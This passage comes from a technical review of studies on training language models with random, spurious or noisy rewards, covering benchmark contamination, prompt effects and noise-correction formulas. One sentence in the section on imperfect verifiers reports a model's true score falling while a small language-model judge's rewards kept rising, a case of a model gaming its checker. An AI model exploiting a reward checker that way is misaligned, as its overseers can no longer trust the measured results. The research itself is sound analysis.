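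### Questions made of random tokens

The theorem about gradients implies that the prompts influence where random updates move the model. To test this, *Probe with Participation Trophies* replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. In one condition, it kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the other, it made the whole prompt random. It trained the last mid-training checkpoint 32 times in each condition and tested the resulting models on real arithmetic questions.

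With the instruction, final accuracy ranged from 0% to 68.5%, and half of the runs moved up or down by more than 10 points. Without the instruction, no run changed by that much, and every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The difference remained highly significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

The model changed more in runs with the instruction, but not necessarily for the better. Four of these 32 runs gained more than 10 points, eight ended at or below 5%, and the average fell slightly. No run without the instruction gained more than 10 points, but this difference could be due to chance. The team also removed digits and words such as "solve" and "answer" from the fully random prompts, so the random strings differed between the conditions and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

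Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly, with final scores from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it. Llama-3.1-8B had one large gain and three collapses with the instruction. A gain therefore does not require real questions. A prompt that elicits the model's way of doing mathematics seems to be enough for random rewards to change it, for better or worse.

### What each account predicts

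| Test | Clipping amplifies habits (Shao and colleagues) | Strong models lose less (*Exploration vs Exploitation*) | Readiness and prompt (*Probe with Participation Trophies*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without clipping | No reliable gain | Gains still possible | Gains still possible |
| Which models gain | Those whose existing habits work well | Those already mostly right on the training questions | Those at a late enough stage of training |
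| Two models, same responses and rewards | No reliable gain unless clipping acts | Same loss of signal for both | Different results |
| Prompt without a task | Not specified | Not specified | Little change |

OLMo2-7B improved when clipping was absent or inactive, which is evidence against Shao and colleagues' account as a general explanation. Their observation about habits still holds, because most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards came from problems where it switched to Python. The account based on strength correctly predicts gains without clipping, but it doesn't easily explain why some OLMo2 checkpoints improved from starting scores below 20%, or why the same responses affected two models differently.

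Reachability fits the widest range of results, partly because it is less specific. It measures a model's readiness by how much the model improves in training, so predicting which model will improve requires running at least some of that training. The paper leaves the mechanism open and allows that it could be superficial, such as a better way of choosing tokens that yields correct answers more often.

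None of the three explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at every nonzero reward probability that Shao and colleagues tried, while most of the OLMo2 runs didn't improve. One plausible reason is Qwen's starting point. Its default prompt kept its score well below its ability, so many random changes could raise the score. Testing this would take many runs from a prompt that already draws out the model's ability, with and without clipping. If the starting point is the reason, most of the gain should disappear in both cases.

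## Were the gains partly memorised test questions?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many of the MATH-500 questions before its training on random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that this contamination is the main reason spurious rewards raised its score. The evidence of contamination is strong, but the evidence that it caused the gains is much weaker. A poor prompt can account for about as much of the gain from random rewards as contamination can, and other models have improved on questions they can't have memorized.

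### Completing a question from its first words

*Reasoning or Memorization?* cut test questions short and checked whether a model could complete them word for word. One MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and then reached the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

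Models can sometimes guess the end of a question they have never seen. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of them exactly. Guessing gets much harder when more is missing, so the results for the first 60% are more informative:

| Test set | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
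| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, which completed none of their questions. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination. MinervaMath shows almost no sign of contamination, even though it dates from 2022, before the models came out. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledge possible contamination because they used MATH's training questions, which closely resemble its validation questions.

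The team also checked whether the model's continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 2.4%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because this untuned Llama model got only 1.6% right with whole questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It got 43.6% right with whole questions and 15.0% with truncated ones, so it kept about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 72.2% right with whole questions and kept about three-quarters.

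A model that correctly answers a truncated question may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, rather than memorized the answer. The Qwen models' continuations contained coherent working and sometimes Python code, so the team suspects that the pretraining data included published solutions as well as questions. If so, the memorization and Python explanations overlap, because some of the programs Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes may be memorized solutions.

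### Arithmetic that nobody had published

Contamination may explain why random rewards helped Qwen and not Llama. The team considered one other explanation, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit even from noisy updates. If so, they reasoned, random rewards should also help on questions that Qwen can't have seen.

It therefore wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. A five-step example is

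$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing each time. An exact-match checker would almost never have rewarded the model, because the answers have many decimal places. The team replaced it with a graded reward, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the reference and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant:

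$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the reference is 200, an answer of 199.9 earns about 0.95, 198 earns about 0.5, and 600 earns nothing.

Training on this reward steadily raised the model's score, measured by the same formula. With random rewards, training was unstable and the score stayed near its starting level or rose slightly. The small gains mostly disappeared when the problems grew from five steps to ten, and the team thinks they came from learning the answer format. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, the score collapsed quickly.

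The team also had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times and kept the best score as a rough ceiling on what it could already do. The model trained on correct rewards beat this ceiling, which is evidence of real improvement because a model that had only become more consistent would have trouble beating its best of 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its ceiling even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting score.

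The experiment shows that random rewards are no substitute for accurate ones on long arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in more than contamination:

- Switching to Python should help less on RandomCalculation. A model that can't run its program has to do the same arithmetic to predict the output.
- The graded reward carries more information than the usual 1 or 0, so the comparison favours correct rewards more than an ordinary RLVR run would.
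- Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak at ten-step arithmetic, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* predicts that random rewards help only models that are already mostly right.

The team therefore goes too far in claiming that the result rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. New questions of the same type and difficulty as MATH-500 would have been a better test.

### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

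Random rewards can't tell a model which answers to recall, so an explanation based on memorization must also show how they could bring out memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes clipping as the mechanism. If a token starts at a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The lower limit, 0.68, can have an effect. Below it, clipping on average pushes the probability back up. The paper concludes that training with random rewards keeps strengthening likely tokens, including memorized answers. But this push occurs only after the probability has fallen below 0.68, so clipping could preserve a memorized answer but not strengthen it, as with the habit of writing Python.

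The team also compared the wording of responses from before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for RandomCalculation. The team takes the higher figure as a sign of recall. However, the gap was just as large with correct rewards (0.56 against about 0.2), and solutions in familiar mathematical prose may repeat more wording than long calculations do.

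Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory in the network itself. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after reading the question and the earlier tokens. The perplexity is then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

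A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that it was as uncertain as when choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels for 150 steps, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. The researchers call this divergence the "Perplexity Paradox" and take it as a sign that the model had switched from reasoning to recalling answers. In Llama and OLMo2 models, both perplexities rose.

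The fall in answer perplexity and rise in full-text perplexity don't distinguish recall from other kinds of improvement. A model that gets more questions right will usually assign higher probability to the correct answers, whatever the reason. Rising full-text perplexity is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to predict questions. It rose in the Llama and OLMo2 models too. Only the Qwen model improved, so only it could show answer perplexity falling alongside improvement.

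Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They compared "leaked" questions, which the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, with questions it got right both times. When they restored the original weights of one component in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy barely changed on the questions the model had always got right.

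The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question. The researchers count a question as leaked because the model learned to answer it, so the label can't also be evidence that the model had memorized it. Someone who believed that the gains came from Python could run the same analysis and call the layers it identifies the Python layers. The researchers also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of the text. They report that the untrained model gets 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right, which is hard to reconcile with defining leaked questions as ones that model got wrong.

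Their most specific experiment weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only on questions that a small classifier flagged as likely to be leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly answered correctly, and the intervention made the model get 19 of the 128 wrong again. The classifier flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so scores there didn't change.

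This is good evidence that some of the gains depend on a small set of neurons. It is less clear whether those neurons hold memorized answers, since the classifier may have learned to recognize the style of MATH-500 questions. Even if they do, 109 of the 128 gains survived. A firmer test would be to train a model on a known set of questions and check whether the method picks out only those questions.

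### Was the starting score too low?

Shao and colleagues' own tests with other prompts suggested that their starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the official Qwen figures or a standardized evaluation. They found that the starting scores in most of the papers were significantly too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured correctly. Other evaluations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 had found scores of about 64%, while Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%.

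Some of the official scores were obtained with worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven, but argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt alone. A more serious objection is that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score and leave the gain intact. Settling this would require measuring both models in the same way, with the best prompt for each.

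*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides part of that comparison by testing the untrained model with and without the official chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a base model that had not been tuned to work with the template.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with template, likeliest token each time | 50.6% |
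| Untrained, without template, average of 16 samples | 68.5% |
| Untrained, without template, likeliest token each time | 72.2% |
| After random rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 70.8% |
| After correct rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 78.5% |

Removing the template raised the score by about as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards. The team concludes that the gains come largely from the model adapting to the template. The scores come from two research groups with different evaluation settings, so differences of a few points mean little. Only the model trained on correct rewards is clearly ahead of the best untrained score, by about 6 points.

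Training can also raise a score by changing how often the model answers at all. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this among the confounds behind many headline results, alongside contamination and unequal computing budgets for trained and untrained models. This effect may have contributed to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains, since the untrained model often gave no readable answer.

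Differences in set-up make it even harder to compare results across teams. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They capped responses at 1,024 tokens, trained on MATH questions instead of DeepScaleR, and used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

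### Gains that memorized questions can't explain

*Exploration vs Exploitation* makes two arguments against contamination. The first is that its training questions, from DeepScaleR, come from sources that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's published list of training data. This doesn't address the main charge, that the model had seen the test questions. It is also doubtful as a claim about the training questions, because DeepScaleR draws on AMC and AIME problems, and the truncation test shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite many problems from those contests.

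The second argument is that a distilled Llama model gained more from random rewards than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated. The Qwen result suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce large gains. The Llama result can't show that contamination is unnecessary, because the paper acknowledges that both the original Llama model and the DeepSeek model used for the distillation show contamination on MATH-500.

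*Mirage or Method?* (2025) provides better evidence that models can improve without contamination. It studied several surprising results, including claims that rewards need not be very accurate. It applied the truncation test to different combinations of model and task, and found two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, that showed no contamination but suited both of its models well. The paper concludes that contamination isn't necessary for the surprising results, and that how well a task suits the model predicts them better than contamination does.

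In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, some OLMo2 checkpoints also made large gains on newly generated problems, but these were of a type they had recently trained on. Familiarity with a type of problem may therefore matter even when the model has never seen the particular question.

These results limit the use of random rewards as a test for contamination. Such a test would train a model on coin-toss rewards and treat any gain on a benchmark as a sign that the benchmark was in the model's training data. The OLMo2 checkpoints would fail this test even on brand-new problems, as would any model that starts with a bad prompt. A contaminated model can also pass. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct correctly answered 31.8% of MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each one, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet it hardly improved with any reward. It may already have been using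 what it had memorised. The truncation test needs less compute and measures contamination more directly.

### How much could contamination explain?

No experiment has measured the share of the MATH-500 gain that came from memorized questions. Yan and colleagues undid 19 of 128 gains (15%) by weakening certain neurons. That figure underestimates the share if those neurons hold only part of the memory, and overestimates it if they do something else.

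Newer tests suggest that memorisation explains a larger share of the gains. The random reward added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of a fifth of the questions, but none of the spurious rewards added more than 4.5 points on AIME 2025. If the two exams were otherwise equivalent, more than half of the AIME 2024 gain would come from the model's familiarity with the older questions. But the difference is only about two questions, and the newer exam may have been harder. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small gain after training with spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which fits better with learning a format than with recall.

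The low starting score and contamination can both help explain the MATH-500 gain. With the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 53.6% without it. The template therefore seems to suppress what the model remembers as well as what it can work out, and training that overcomes this effect would bring back both. On this reading, there was so much to gain because the prompt was poor, and the recovered score is so high partly because of contamination. Contamination could account for anywhere from a small part of the MATH-500 gain to more than half of it, but it can't explain the gains on newly generated problems.

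## How much random error in the reward can training withstand?

Training can withstand a lot of random error if the checker is right more often than chance. In two experiments, Qwen models trained with the rewards reversed on 30% or 40% of questions finished only 2 to 4 points behind models trained on correct rewards. Errors on single responses seem to do more damage than errors on whole questions. Random error also hurt Llama models more, and losses reached 30.7 points in one set of experiments. The results differ mainly because the teams used different models, trained for different lengths of time, and did not all penalize the model for drifting from its starting point.

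### Why random errors shrink the signal

If errors are random, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. The checker then has just two error rates, a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ on wrong responses and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$ on correct ones.

Let $r^*$ be the reward that a perfect checker would give and $\tilde r$ the reward that the actual checker gives. A correct response earns 1 with probability $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability $\rho^+$. Both cases fit one formula:

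$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The constant $\rho^+$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains for response $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)\big] = J\,\big(r^*_i - \mathrm{mean}(r^*)\big), \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. (It has nothing to do with the score after training that the definition of reachability also writes as $J$.)

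| False positives | False negatives | Average reward, correct response | Average reward, wrong response | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, a perfect checker puts the correct ones 0.5 above the group average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the expected rewards are 0.8 for correct responses and 0.1 for wrong ones, with an average of 0.45. The correct responses are now 0.35 above the average and the wrong ones 0.35 below, which is 70% of the original signal. If the checker randomly flips 40% of its verdicts, 20% of the signal is left. If it flips half of them, no signal is left, because correct and wrong responses have the same expected reward.

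GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes random errors more harmful on hard questions. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, a perfect checker gives mostly zeros. The standard deviation is only 0.3, so dividing by it magnifies the advantage of the rare correct response. Flipping 40% of the verdicts gives many wrong responses a reward of 1, which raises the standard deviation to 0.49. The average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses falls from 3.33 to 0.41, or 12% of its original size. Without the division, it would fall to 20%.

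These figures are averages. In a single group, a checker that flips 40% of its verdicts produces rewards that look almost as random as coin tosses and push the model nearly as hard as coin tosses would. Training has to average over many groups before the remaining fifth of the signal becomes detectable.

### Slower learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors only slow training down or can change where it ends up. They treated each question as a choice between correct and wrong answers, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes during GRPO training as

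$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive and falls towards zero if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts at random.

On this account, a checker with a positive $J$ affects how fast the model learns but not how well it eventually performs. The paper estimates that a model with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps. This estimate is optimistic for the last stage of training. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the remaining error falls with the inverse square of training time. With any false negatives, it falls only with the inverse of training time, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 times as long instead of ten.

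The equation rests on several assumptions:

- The error rates don't depend on what the response contains.
- Groups are large enough, and updates small enough, for averages to describe what happens.
- Nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point.
- The model already answers the question correctly some of the time.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems, using test suites as the correct checker and randomly flipping verdicts on individual responses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight responses and no penalty for drift from the starting model. Each run took two passes through the data (1,410 steps), and the team ran each setting five times. The starting model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

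| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row of the table. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up or stayed permanently lower, and the paper leaves the question open.

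The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly large for a reward only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that the training software made the collapse worse. The software gives zero reward to any response that exceeds the length limit, so if a deteriorating model writes longer responses, it also receives more false negatives, which lowers $J$ further.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The paper links this result to its analysis of late training, but under that analysis false negatives should slow training more. The low starting accuracy is a better explanation. At 12.8%, the formula $J/\sigma$ gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the checker that rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. Using groups of only eight responses narrows this difference but does not reverse it. When correct responses are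 rare, a checker that rewards few responses separates correct from wrong ones more clearly, even if it misses most of the correct ones.

### Flipping a whole question or a single response

Mathematics models have tolerated higher error rates than these. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained with PPO, the older algorithm with a learned baseline, and flipped the reward for every response to selected questions, so that correct responses lost it and wrong ones gained it. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, and to 75.85% with correct rewards. With half of the questions flipped it learned nothing, as $J = 0$ predicts. The gain at 40% therefore depended on the reward carrying some information, unlike the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from coin tosses.

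The starting score of 4.82% is suspiciously low, though, since Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test. Much of the rise in Lv and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the model learning to answer in the format the checker reads. A model can learn that quickly, and a weak signal may be enough to teach it.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, collapsing with only 30% of questions flipped. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, so the equation predicts only slower learning. The sign of $J$ therefore isn't enough to predict what every model will do.

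Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested directly whether errors do less harm when they hit a whole group at once. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on 374 Python problems from MBPP. Each problem has three tests, and a response's reward is the share of them it passes. They kept the error rate at 10% but varied which results flipped together, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. They then scored the models on 90 other problems with the real tests.

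| Results that flip together | Final reward, Qwen3 8B | Final reward, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, all responses in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, all responses in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping rewards for whole groups had almost no effect on scores, while flipping them within groups lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

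One possible reason is how GRPO computes advantages. Flipping every reward in a group turns 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage but keeps its size. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is exactly 0.8 times the correct one, whatever the difficulty of the question. When the model always solves a question, all four rewards are equal, so the group gives no training signal, and flipping all four from 1 to 0 doesn't change that. Flipping only one reward produces 1, 1, 1, 0, and GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −1.73. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, about a third of such groups would contain a false contrast like this. The effects cancel on average, but they add random movement on questions the model has already mastered, which become more common as training goes on.

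Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. With correct rewards, the model averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. The average stayed within 1 point of that up to 20% flips, then fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. At 40% the loss was substantial, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt peaked at 75.6%, against 81.4% with correct rewards. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts did not fall, so the model could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably.

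The paper's title claims more than these results show. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the paper says it doesn't establish a safe error rate. The errors also never affected the 0.25 penalty for a response without a properly marked code block, so the model got reliable feedback on format even when the test results were useless. A smaller check on graduate-level science questions found no loss at 30% flips, but it had one run per setting, and even correct rewards raised the score only from 54% to 60%.

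The results were very different when a language model replaced the tests as the checker. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.871. A judge's errors depend on what the response contains, so the theory of random error doesn't cover them. Egashira and colleagues also found that $J$ and the overall error rate predict training results poorly when errors are systematic.

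Errors by rule-based checkers seem to lie between the two patterns that Plesner and colleagues compared. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors on responses to the same question, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

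Correlated errors can also erase a group's comparison instead of reversing it. Suppose the checker rejects every correct response on 20% of questions and, independently, accepts every wrong response on 10%. Then 72% of groups keep their true comparison, 2% have it reversed, and 26% give every response the same reward, which provides no training signal. The average signal is 0.7 times the true one, as before, but most of the loss comes from the groups with uniform rewards.

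### Why one set of experiments lost up to 30 points

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random error permanently lowers the accuracy a model can reach. Gupta and Joshi report that when they flipped rewards independently for each response, their models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, and the size of the loss depended strongly on the model.

Their theory differs from that of Rad and colleagues in one main respect. It includes the original GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy, usually the starting model. Training then stops where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty, and a weaker signal moves that point back towards the start. If $p_0$ is the starting chance of a correct answer and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the final chance $p$ satisfies, apart from a tiny constant,

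$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(p)}\right)}$$

Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the penalty weight is 1. With correct rewards, its accuracy ends close to 100%. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives it ends at about 82%, and with 40% of verdicts flipped it ends at about 60%. More training won't help, because the model has reached the balance point.

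The size of the effect depends on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the same model reaches about 98% even with 40% of verdicts flipped. The proof shows that random error always lowers the end point, but a weak penalty can make the loss too small to notice. Rad and colleagues get the same kind of balance point when they add a penalty to their equation, so the two theories disagree about the end point because the original equation has no penalty.

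A penalty is probably not the only cause of the large losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so models that learned more slowly had no time to catch up. They also left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

Training length also helps explain why the other experiments differ in how much of the gain they lost at a given $J$. The Qwen2.5-3B runs lost 28% of the clean gain at $J = 0.7$, while Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 5% of its gain at $J = 0.2$. The 3B model was working on hard problems and was still improving when training stopped, so any slowdown lowered its final score. The 7B model had a very large and probably easy gain to make. If both of its runs had nearly finished making it, most of the delay would no longer show in their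 final scores.

Models may also differ in how stable they are under correct rewards. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 with correct rewards but ended at 0.505, and a single run with 10% of groups flipped ended at 0.542. If a model gets worse even with correct rewards, its collapse under noisy ones can't be attributed to the noise alone. Nobody seems to have varied the model, training length and penalty in one experiment, so the explanation for the whole pattern still relies on comparing studies with different tasks.

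### Correcting the reward when the error rates are known

If the error rates are known, a developer can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their backward correction solves the formula for the expected reward to recover the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

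With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a response the checker accepts gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286, and one it rejects gets (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. The checker accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so the average reward for a correct response is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. The average for a wrong response is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect checker would give.

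The correction restores the average reward but not the information lost to the checker's errors. If the checker flips 40% of its verdicts, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2. They still average 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, but each one is very noisy. Overestimating the error rates adds more noise because it shrinks the correction's denominator. Accuracy fell when Cai and colleagues deliberately overestimated them.

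Their forward correction avoids the division. It replaces the reward with a weight of $\rho^-$ for an accepted response and $\rho^- - 1$ for a rejected one, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. A correct response averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore pushes wrong responses down and doesn't push correct ones in either direction, which makes correct ones more likely. This method needs only the false-negative rate, and its results barely changed when the team supplied a slightly wrong value.

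Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Corrected rewards of 1.286 and −0.143 would produce exactly the same advantages as the original rewards of 1 and 0. So Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the training objective. This complicates the comparison with uncorrected training, since the two runs also differ in whether GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group.

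That difference may matter because the uncorrected rewards already push training in the right direction on average. Random errors weaken this push by a factor of $J$, but a larger learning rate could make up for much of the loss. Restoring the push's strength should help most when a penalty for drift opposes it.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the team sends a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 100 responses and rejects 500, and TinyV overturns two of a sample of 50 rejections. The estimate is then 20 false negatives among 120 correct responses, or 17%. The method assumes that the checker's acceptances and TinyV's verdicts are correct.

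The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests with the natural errors of a rule-based checker.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker plus TinyV appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
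| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction raised the plain checker's result by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using TinyV only to overturn rejections lowered the average for three of the four models. El Mansouri and colleagues developed a similar correction and tested it with learned reward models whose error rates they had estimated from data. It improved results by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

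Some of these gains may come from something other than removing errors. When El Mansouri and colleagues added artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction beat the same model trained on correct rewards, and they suggest that the correction also steadies training. Cai and colleagues set the false negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with 20% false positives throughout. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though $J$ was positive for both kinds of format. The forward correction, which assumes a single error rate, still raised the average to 31.9%. A method that fixes only the average error shouldn't turn a loss into a gain of that size, so the change in normalization may have contributed.

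Both corrections assume that the checker is better than chance and that its error rates are the same for every question and response. The backward correction also requires the false-positive rate, and measuring it generally takes the kind of outside audit that Moya and colleagues call for. If errors depend on the question, as they do when a reference answer is wrong, the corrections can fail even when the developer knows the true rates.

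## What do wrong reference answers do to training?

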